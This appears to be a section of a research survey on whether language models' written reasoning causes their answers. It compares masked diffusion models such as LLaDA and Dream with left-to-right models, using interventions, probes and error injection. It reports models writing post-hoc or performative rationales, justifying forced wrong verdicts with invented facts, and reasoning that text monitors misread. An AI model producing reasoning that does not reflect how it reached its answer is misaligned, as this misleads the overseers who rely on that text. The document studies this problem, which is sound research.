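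### Necessity, sufficiency and mediation

A rationale can cause an answer in more than one sense. We write A(q, r) for the answer the model gives to question q when rationale r is on the canvas.

The rationale is necessary if the model would have answered differently without it. A test swaps r for other text r′, or for masks, and changes nothing else:

$$A(q, r') \neq A(q, r)$$

The rationale is sufficient if placing it on the canvas produces the answer even in a run that would otherwise have ended differently. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses a weaker definition, under which the rationale is sufficient if someone who saw only the rationale could predict the answer. A rationale can meet that definition without having influenced the model. In the pens example, a reader can work out from "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2" that the answer is 10, whether the model wrote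 those tokens before "10" or after it.

Mediation concerns the route from the question to the answer. Let R(q) be the rationale that the model writes for q, and let Y be 1 if the model gives some particular answer and 0 otherwise. Changing the question from q to q′ can affect Y indirectly, through the rationale, or directly:

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[Y(q, R(q'))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(q, R(q))]$$

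$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[Y(q', R(q))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(q, R(q))]$$

If the prompt influenced the answer only through the rationale, its direct effect would be zero. Jia and colleagues give an example where the direct effect is not zero. When a misleading hint is added to the prompt, the model switches its answer to match, but the rationale hardly changes and never mentions the hint.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning from whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next. A model might be able to answer a question without a rationale and still follow a bad one it is given. Most of the experiments on masked diffusion models test whether the model follows a rationale, not whether it needed one.

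### Three causal structures

A rationale and an answer can agree for three reasons. The model may have derived the answer from the rationale, derived the rationale from the answer, or computed both from the question in its hidden states without either text influencing the other.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, used an intervention to distinguish such structures in left-to-right models. They replaced GPT-4's reasoning with random reasoning. On multiplication, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0%, so the answer depended on the written steps. On addition, it fell only from 99.8% to 99.4%, but adding "I think the answer is" and a wrong number to the prompt lowered it to 82.6%. For addition, the prompt therefore affected the answer directly, and the written steps made no measurable difference.

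A reader could not have distinguished the two cases by reading the responses. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) points out that a rationale with no causal link to the answer is hard to spot unless it contradicts the answer.

In a left-to-right model, an answer printed last cannot influence the rationale above it, although a hidden calculation can influence both. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a case of this kind, in which a simple probe could read the final answer from the network's activations before the reasoning began. A masked diffusion model adds the possibility that the answer token itself shapes the rationale. Ideally, two interventions would distinguish the three structures:

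| Structure | Change the rationale and predict the answer again | Change the answer and predict the rationale again |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale led to answer | Answer changes | Rationale stays the same |
| Answer led to rationale | Answer stays the same | Rationale changes |
| Hidden computation led to both | Both stay the same | Both stay the same |

A masked diffusion model will often respond to both interventions, because it is trained to predict any missing token from whatever else is visible. The interventions show what the network does with an altered sequence. Explaining what happened in the original run also requires knowing which tokens were visible when the decoder selected the answer.

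### What the order of commitment rules out

Suppose the standard sampler commits the answer at step 117 and part of the rationale at step 200. That part was not in the input when the network predicted the answer, and the answer never changes afterwards, so the later text could not have affected it.

In a run that matches the typical figures Yeom and colleagues measured for LLaDA-8B on MATH-500, with 512 positions and 77% backfill, the rationale has about 490 tokens. Around 113 of them are visible when the decoder commits the answer, and it adds the other 377 later.

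Those 377 tokens did not cause the answer, because their positions were still blank when the model settled on it. If the decisive equation is among them, it could be a justification made up to fit the answer, or the network may have done the same calculation in its hidden states before settling on the answer and written it down later.

The 113 earlier tokens could have influenced the answer, but it is impossible to tell from the log whether they did. They might contain the decisive equation, only headings and a restatement of the problem, or even the answer itself. If the decoder first commits "so the total is 48" and then fills the answer region with "48", the sentence is logged as earlier reasoning, although the decoder had already chosen 48 when it committed that sentence. A low backfill is just as ambiguous, because when Dream commits 98% of its rationale before the answer, the answer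 could depend on all of that text or very little of it.

When an answer has several tokens, a rationale token that the decoder commits between the first and second digits could have influenced the second digit but not the first. Such cases can't be identified if the log records only the median commitment step as the time of the answer.

Tokens that the decoder commits in the same step cannot have influenced each other either. That includes the answer and the text that Prophet fills in when it exits. If the two agree, it is because the network predicted both from the same question and the same visible text. The entropy exit leaves blanks in the rationale. If a user had the model fill them in, it would predict every new token from a canvas that already held the answer.

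The argument depends on commitments being permanent. Some decoders mask committed tokens again or pass predictions from one step to the next. With these decoders, a token that became final at step 200 may have been visible earlier, or may have influenced the answer while it was still a prediction.

### Why a settled prediction is weaker evidence

Suppose the right answer ranks first from step 64 onwards, but blocks keep the decoder from committing it until step 250. The text written in between could still affect the committed answer, because the network computes the prediction at step 250 afresh, from an input that includes nearly the whole rationale.

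The decoder would have given the same answer if it had stopped at step 64, so the text it filled in after that step was not necessary. But the final pass may still have relied on that text, and different text might have changed the answer. Similarly, someone who guesses a sum correctly and then works it out on paper may well take the final answer from the paper.

The convergence figures that Li and colleagues measured with blocks and the "Answer:" suffix show, at most, that many of the answers did not need the rest of the rationale. Even that assumes the early predictions would not have changed later.

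### Sound rationales written from the answer

Researchers can also supply the answer before the model generates its reasoning. Horvitz and colleagues took the 1,419 of 7,473 GSM8K training problems that LLaDA's instruction-tuned version had got wrong. They wrote the correct answer into the answer region before decoding and had the model fill in the reasoning. GPT-4o rated 43% of the resulting rationales correct, and a Qwen model trained to grade mathematical reasoning rated 38% correct. For the base version of LLaDA, the figures were 36% and 31%.

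In one problem, a woman runs at 6 mph for 20 minutes and then walks at 2 mph for 30 minutes. LLaDA first calculated that she walked 2 miles, for a total of 4. With the correct total of 3 already on the canvas, it wrote that she walked 1 mile and added the distances correctly. Someone who read only the second response couldn't tell that the answer had come first, so a sound rationale does not prove that the model used it to reach the answer.

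In other attempts, the visible reasoning contradicted the answer. In one problem, the goal is to find the cheapest way to buy 48 pounds of flour, and the correct answer is 50 dollars, for five 10-pound bags. With 50 already filled in as the answer, LLaDA wrote that 48/10 gives 4 bags costing 40 dollars, and did not change the 50.

It's unclear how much of the 40% success rate is due to the supplied answer. LLaDA might have solved some of these problems on a second attempt without it, and Horvitz and colleagues do not report that control. They compare their method with putting the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. On 1,000 of the failed problems, GPT-4o rated 44.1% of the rationales correct when the answer was placed in its final position and 37.0% when it was given as a hint. The gap was much larger for the base model, with 33.9% rated correct using their method and 13.5% using the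 hint.

### Rationales for a wrong verdict

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, ran the opposite test by forcing LLaDA-8B to justify wrong answers. The model had to decide whether a claim from the web was true or false, given a set of questions and answers as evidence. Without forcing, LLaDA settled on its verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the rationale first.

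Devasier wrote the wrong verdict onto the canvas and had LLaDA fill in a rationale of about 48 tokens. LLaDA's rationale supported the wrong verdict in 56% of cases, as judged by another language model, mostly with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. For example, one claim gave October 26, 2020 as the date of Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. Given the verdict that this claim was false, LLaDA wrote that the real date was September 26, although the evidence contained no dates.

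In the other 44% of cases, the rationale contradicted the forced verdict and supported the correct one. So an answer already on the canvas influences the rationale but does not fully control it, because the evidence in the prompt favors the correct verdict.

### Does partial reasoning change the predicted answer?

Horvitz and colleagues also have evidence that seems to favor the rationale as a cause. They had LLaDA solve GSM8K problems from left to right with a reserved answer region. At each stage, they scored the unfinished rationale by the probability that the model gave to the correct answer a*:

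$$S = \sum_{j} \log p(a_j = a_j^* \mid q, r_{\text{visible}})$$

This score predicted the correctness of the final answer better than a separate seven-billion-parameter model trained to grade reasoning steps. The same calculation was much less informative with two left-to-right models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, until late in the response.

The correlation doesn't show that the answer's probability responds to the quality of the rationale, because it compares different problems. On an easy problem, the model may favor the right answer from the start and finish correctly whatever the rationale contains. Showing an effect of the rationale would require comparing good and bad partial rationales for the same problem.

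Their test on the 1,419 rationales written from a supplied answer comes a little closer. They revealed each rationale from left to right and averaged the score over all the steps. In about 74% of pairs, a rationale that GPT-4o had judged correct scored higher than one it had judged wrong. The model's prediction of the answer seems to reflect the quality of the text to some extent. But these pairs also mix easy and hard problems, so difficulty could explain part of the result.

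Delaying the answer while the model writes gives more direct evidence. In the four-option test by Yeom and colleagues, delaying the answer letter changed that letter about four times as often as delaying one rationale token did, for both LLaDA-8B and Dream. The network and the question were the same in every condition, so the text on the canvas must have caused the change.

Delaying the answer usually helped in that test, but it hurt in Devasier's, which blocked the verdict until the model had written a given share of the rationale.

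| Share of rationale written first | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The model's early verdict was often right but changed to a wrong one as the rationale grew. The first quarter of the output was mostly formatting, which would explain why accuracy didn't fall until after that point. So the rationale did influence the verdict, but it made the verdict less accurate. Devasier attributes this to errors in the rationale, which pull the verdict away from the correct judgment the model had already made from the evidence.

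To test this, he gave the model finished rationales, masked words such as "true" and "supported" that would reveal the verdict, and had it predict only the verdict. Accuracy was 57.3% with the rationales LLaDA had written for wrong verdicts and 97.1% with rationales written by human fact-checkers.

Part of the drop to 57.3% comes from a bias toward answering "False". LLaDA got 73.4% of the false claims right but only 17.2% of the true ones, and Devasier suspects a learned bias toward treating claims under scrutiny as false. Those figures imply that about 71% of the claims were false, so a model that always answered "False" would score almost the same as LLaDA did in the most delayed condition. Still, the gap between 57.3% and 97.1% is far too large if the rationale had no effect on the answer.

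### Reopening a committed answer

Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested how strongly a rationale influences an answer when new evidence arrives late. They turned 150 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each question requires facts from more than one article, into multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt suggested one wrong option as a user's unverified belief. The canvas had 160 positions for evidence, 64 for the rationale and one for the answer letter.

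Each run took 32 steps. The evidence positions stayed masked until step 20, when the experimenters filled them with correct evidence (the original supporting passages), corrupt evidence (the same passages with the right answer replaced by the wrong option from the prompt), or a statement that no supporting passage was available. At step 24, they left the canvas alone, masked the answer letter again, or masked both the letter and the whole rationale. After masking, the decoder filled the masked rationale positions first and the letter last.

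The table gives accuracy averaged over Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA.

| Evidence | Nothing reopened | Answer reopened | Answer and rationale reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.3% | 55.6% | 96.7% |
| None available | 41.3% | 42.0% | 33.6% |
| Corrupt | 41.3% | 37.1% | 8.7% |

The first column is constant because the model had committed every letter before the evidence appeared. Information that appears after the commitment cannot affect the answer.

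When only the answer was reopened, the model could use the correct evidence but usually didn't. Reopening the rationale as well raised accuracy by 41.1 points. A longer rewrite might help regardless of the evidence, so Liao and Li subtracted the change in accuracy in runs without evidence. Rewriting had lowered accuracy in those runs, so the estimated effect rose to 49.6 points.

Reopening the rationale made the models follow whatever evidence was on the canvas, but it did not make them more accurate in general. When the evidence was corrupt, they chose the planted wrong option 90.0% of the time after both the rationale and the answer had been reopened, compared with 51.1% when only the answer had been.

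The models also tended to return to their original answers. Given correct evidence, they regenerated their original answer letter in 71.8% of runs when the rationale stayed in place and in 43.3% when it was removed. The lower figure is close to the minimum one could expect, because about 41% of the original letters were already correct and a model that followed the evidence perfectly would choose those again.

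Liao and Li isolated the effect of the rationale more cleanly in a related test on arithmetic problems. They gave Dream and LLaDA the same evidence at either step 2 or step 20, then reopened only the answer at step 24. By then, the two canvases in each pair differed only in the rationale, yet the final answers disagreed in 26.7% of pairs. When they also removed the rationale, making the canvases identical, the answers matched in all 300 pairs.

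All the figures above come from runs at a temperature of zero. On a smaller set of 50 questions, the effect of reopening the rationale was about 60 points for Dream and LLaDA at that temperature. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, the effect fell to 13.8 points, which was still clearly above zero.

### Swapping rationales between runs

Removing a rationale shows that its presence matters, but not which part of it does. Liao and Li therefore ran each question twice, supplying correct evidence at step 2 in one run and corrupt evidence at step 2 in the other. At step 24, they copied the rationale from one run into the other, masked the answer and let the model choose again. As a control, they shuffled the copied tokens among the same positions.

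| Evidence on the canvas | Rationale from the correct-evidence run | Rationale from the corrupt-evidence run | Shuffled rationale from the other run | No rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70.4% | 54.0% | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Corrupt | 48.2% | 29.1% | 23.8% | 9.1% |

Coherent rationales moved the rebuilt answers 28.3 points further towards the rationales' original answers than shuffled ones did. This overstates the effect of the swap itself, because replacing a run's own rationale with the other run's moved accuracy by 17.8 points on average. The remaining 10.5 points arise because shuffled text influenced the answer less than the run's own rationale did, which left the model freer to follow the evidence on the canvas. Shuffling also makes the text ungrammatical, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a rationale's meaning from that of its fluency.

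The first two columns also allow a rough mediation analysis. Corrupting both the evidence and the rationale lowered accuracy by 41.3 points, from 70.4% to 29.1%. On average, changing only the rationale accounts for 17.8 of those points, and changing only the evidence accounts for the other 23.5. For these rebuilt answers, about 43% of the evidence's effect therefore came through the rationale, and the rest was direct.

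Even a rationale written with correct evidence in view lowered the models' score, from 96.9% with no rationale to 70.4%. Many of these rationales must have supported a wrong answer despite the evidence.

Liao and Li also looked for the rationale tokens that kept the old answer in place, using Dream and LLaDA on the 50-question set. They masked each token in turn and measured how much the probability of the old answer changed. When the models were given correct evidence, reopening the most influential half of the rationale raised accuracy to 66%, compared with about 49% for a random half and 99% for the whole rationale. The influence on the answer is therefore spread over much of the rationale rather than confined to a few tokens.

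They also measured the answer's influence on the rationale, by masking the answer and seeing how the probability of each rationale token changed. A quarter of the tokens accounted for 97.3% of the total change. These were mostly different from the tokens that influenced the answer most, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.115.

### Answers in the model's own words

A single letter is an unusual answer, so Liao and Li repeated the test on 100 new questions that had no answer options and allowed 16 positions for a short written answer. They also ran each model from scratch with the evidence in the prompt, to see how well it did without an old rationale. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the right one when the evidence was correct.

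| Model | Answer reopened | Answer and rationale reopened | Difference | Fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 8% | 54% | +46 | 57% |
| iLLaDA | 4% | 67% | +63 | 70% |
| Dream | 65% | 66% | +1 | 64% |

LLaDA and iLLaDA could use the evidence, since they did well from a fresh start, but the old rationale almost completely prevented them from doing so. One possible reason is that, until step 20, the canvas included a statement that no supporting passage was available. If the rationale repeated this, the natural completion was an answer that agreed with it.

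Dream's old rationale did not measurably constrain its written answers, although reopening it had made a 41.3-point difference on the four-option questions after the same subtraction. Whether a rationale constrains the answer therefore depends on the task as well as the model. The cause of Dream's different behavior here is unknown.

### Steering a new answer is not producing the old one

In these experiments, the original answer was on the canvas before step 20, so the rationale that remained at step 24 could include text that the model had written to fit that answer. The rationale may therefore have helped the model rebuild the answer without having caused the original one.

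Devasier's experiment shows that such a loop can occur. He supplied a wrong verdict, had LLaDA write a rationale for it, then erased the verdict and had LLaDA predict one from the rationale. In the Supreme Court example, the rationale contained a date LLaDA had invented, and from it LLaDA predicted the same wrong verdict, that the claim was false. The rationale caused this second verdict, but LLaDA had written it to support the verdict Devasier supplied.

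A rationale might also influence the rebuilt answer just by naming the old one. Devasier masked the words that would reveal the verdict. In their main test, Liao and Li reopened only the answer and left the whole rationale on the canvas, including any sentence that named the old answer.

One result suggests that iLLaDA did not need the old rationale to reach its original answer. When no evidence was available, iLLaDA chose its original letter again in 94.0% of runs after both the letter and the rationale were removed, but in only 57.3% when just the letter was removed. It could evidently return to its first choice from the question and a newly written rationale, while the old rationale tended to lead it to a different answer. Dream and LLaDA did not show this pattern.

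Testing whether the early part of a rationale produced the original answer requires intervening before the decoder commits that answer. In the run with 77% backfill, an experimenter would stop at step 116, with about 113 rationale tokens on the canvas. They would replace those tokens with masks, shuffled copies, or tokens from a run on the same question that reached a different answer, and read the model's prediction from the next pass. If the answer stayed the same under every replacement, the early tokens were not necessary for it. If it changed to match the replacement tokens, the early text had control over the answer when the decoder committed it. Neither Liao and Li nor Devasier ran this test.

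## Do left-to-right models also settle answers before they finish reasoning?

Left-to-right models also often settle on an answer well before they finish reasoning, especially on easy and multiple-choice questions, so early convergence is not unique to diffusion models. The evidence is less direct for left-to-right models because they print their answer last, so researchers can find an earlier one only by interrupting the reasoning or reading the network's internal activations.

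### The early-answering test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a 175-billion-parameter model reason step by step about questions from eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They then cut the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. If r₁:ₖ is the first k of n sentences, the test measures how often the shortened reasoning gives the same answer as the full text:

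$$M(k) = \Pr\left[A(q, r_{1:k}) = A(q, r_{1:n})\right]$$

When M(0) is close to 1, the model usually gives the same answer without reasoning as it does with reasoning. Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

Reasoning that changes answers does not always improve them. LogiQA is a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam. Answers depended on the reasoning more on LogiQA than on any other benchmark except AQuA, but the reasoning raised LogiQA accuracy by only 1 point.

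On seven of the eight benchmarks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, it changed fewer answers when the model was larger or the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already predict the answer confidently.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied a similar test to newer models trained to reason at length. They report that the answer from one model, Qwen3-4B, changed during reasoning on only 32% of queries. But that average includes a task of choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed. After they filtered out brief flips, the answer changed on 33% of multiple-choice questions and 76.5% of maths problems, most of which had numerical answers. An overall figure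 for early answers can therefore depend on the mix of tasks as much as the LLaDA figures depend on the decoder.

Even on the maths problems, about 43% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change. On three harder benchmarks, the share ranged from about 32% to 67%.

Some results, however, suggest that models use their reasoning to reach an answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gave models increasing shares of their own reasoning and found that the probability of the final answer rose in nearly every case. But this probability is averaged over all questions, so the result could still include many answers that were settled from the start.

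### Reading the answer from activations

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- **Probe.** A small classifier reads the network's activations so far and predicts which of four options the model will eventually choose.
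- **Forced answer.** The model has to choose an option immediately, as in the early-answering test.
- **Text monitor.** Another language model reads only the text so far and reports which answer it indicates, if any.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the text doesn't show how far the model has already progressed toward its answer. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

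On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor took much longer to reach similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three started much lower and improved more gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the difference was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so much of its reasoning on the harder questions may have been performative too.

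In one MMLU run, DeepSeek-R1 had to define the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. The model then went through all four options three times, and the probe's prediction never changed. In another run, the probe first predicted an answer that was right only for an older version of Python. Its prediction changed when the model noted the difference between versions.

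The probe can also be used to stop reasoning early. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of its MMLU performance and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of performance and saved 50% of the tokens. The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, possibly for other thresholds. The probe's prediction is used as the answer, so the model writes nothing more after it stops. The rationale is shorter but doesn't have the hastily filled gaps that Prophet can leave.

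### Is the probe reading a decision?

A probe might detect which candidate answer the model is about to mention rather than which one it will choose. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial reasoning problems with several named candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, their probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe trained to predict the final answer from the same activations was right only 22.1% of the time, close to chance.

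The result reversed when they used Qwen3-8B on MMLU with Boppana and colleagues' type of probe. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option, even before the text had mentioned any option. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it wasn't simply solving the questions itself. This supports the MMLU findings in *Reasoning Theater*, but the experiment differs from the earlier one in so many ways that the cause of the reversal is unknown.

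An answer that can be read from a model's activations may still have no effect on its output. To test for an effect, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) altered the activations that predicted whether a model would call a tool. This reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The model then often justified the new decision in its reasoning, much as LLaDA often wrote rationales for wrong verdicts that researchers had placed on its canvas.

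### Early settling on questions that need reasoning

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, left out questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. For the rest, they forced an answer after every sentence and found the sentence that raised the model's confidence most, which they call the commitment boundary. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark. So a model may need some reasoning and still write much more after its answer has settled.

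They then changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems. Changing a fifth of the numbers before the boundary left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the shares fell to 27% and 72%. The later text was unnecessary for the original answer, but corrupting half its numbers still changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs.

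Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family affects the timing more than difficulty does, which seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*. The disagreement may arise because they left out the easy questions that models can answer immediately.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models and reached the opposite conclusion, that the benchmark matters more than the model. At each step, they checked whether the activations favoured the correct answer and whether the text had stated it yet. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. On one benchmark, however, agreement was 89.5%, 19.3% and 89.7% for three sizes of the same model. This pattern is hard to explain by size or difficulty and may partly come from the measure itself.

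### Injecting errors into the reasoning

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests whether a model follows a mistake placed in its reasoning. The experiment takes problems that the model solved correctly in several steps, alters one step, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue. On GSM8K, the alteration changes a number or an operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it inserts a false claim, such as a confident statement that a wrong option is correct.

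The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Injected errors did more damage on benchmarks where Gemma's accuracy was already lower. Without them, its accuracy on the three benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. On GSM8K, it nearly always reached the right answer despite the altered step.

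The kind of error also differed between benchmarks, so the paper includes further tests to separate its effect from that of difficulty. False claims about numbers on GSM8K led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers on hard arithmetic problems did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty therefore matters a great deal, but the kind of error also matters, since false claims on the same hard arithmetic problems led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time.

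The gap between benchmarks is probably smaller than it appears in the table. When two people checked a random sample of Gemma's responses, they attributed 24% of those on BIG-Bench Hard to the injected error, while the paper's automatic labels gave 44%. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the benchmarks stayed in the same order.

The DeepSeek model, which learned from the outputs of a reasoning model, is an exception. It recovered from most injected errors, more often on MMLU than on GSM8K. But recovering from an injected error does not show that a model doesn't need its own reasoning steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) instead removed one step at a time. Removing a step changed the answer of o4-mini, another model trained to reason, 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. It changed the answers of general-purpose models less than 18% of the time.

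Error-injection tests can also make copying look like reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of GSM8K solutions and gave them to Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy fell by 76 points when that third included a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia had removed the line beforehand. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* partly avoids this problem by deleting the rest of the solution, including the original answer line, but some of the false claims it inserts name a wrong answer, which a model could copy. Garcia also reports that the models settled fewer than 5% of final answers early while writing.

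### Difficulty has two different effects

In most of these experiments, answers to harder questions settle later and depend more on the written steps. LLaDA's answers also become less predictable as difficulty rises, yet it is more often answer-first on harder maths problems. Both findings can hold because the answer-first rate measures when the decoder makes an answer permanent relative to the rationale, whereas probes and forced answers measure when the answer becomes predictable. The decoder may commit an early answer even at low confidence.

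A left-to-right model can still change its tentative answer while reasoning because it has not output one yet. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often favoured one or more wrong answers before reaching its final one, and that these runs were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. The standard diffusion sampler allows such revision only until it commits the answer.

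### What a reader can infer from the finished text

| Evidence | Left-to-right model | Masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of an early answer | A probe's prediction or a forced answer | The provisional prediction or the committed token |
| Reasoning text available when the answer becomes permanent | All of it | Only the tokens already committed |
| Order visible in the finished text | Yes | Only as far as known blocks determine it |

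A forced answer shows what a left-to-right model would have answered if it had stopped reasoning at that point. In the actual run, the model generated its answer after all of its reasoning, so an early forced answer cannot rule out that the later reasoning influenced the final one. LLaDA's provisional predictions have the same limitation, but its commitment log shows when text came too late to affect the answer, and left-to-right runs have no equivalent.

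The two kinds of model also differ in how an early answer can affect later reasoning. A left-to-right model keeps the activations from earlier tokens and uses them at every later step, so an answer present only in those activations can affect the text that follows. The standard diffusion sampler keeps no activations between passes, so an uncommitted answer cannot affect later passes in this way.

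A finished left-to-right response shows that the reasoning came before the answer and could have influenced it, but not whether it did. Expressions of doubt, such as "wait, let me check", don't reliably show that the answer was still open. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked less than half as often per step when the probe's confidence was high throughout, but Scalena and colleagues found that hedging and rechecking were common after the answer had settled.

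When a diffusion model generates a response in free order, the reader cannot even tell whether the model generated the reasoning before the answer. If the model decoded in blocks and the answer is in the last block, a reader who knows this can infer almost as much as from a left-to-right response.
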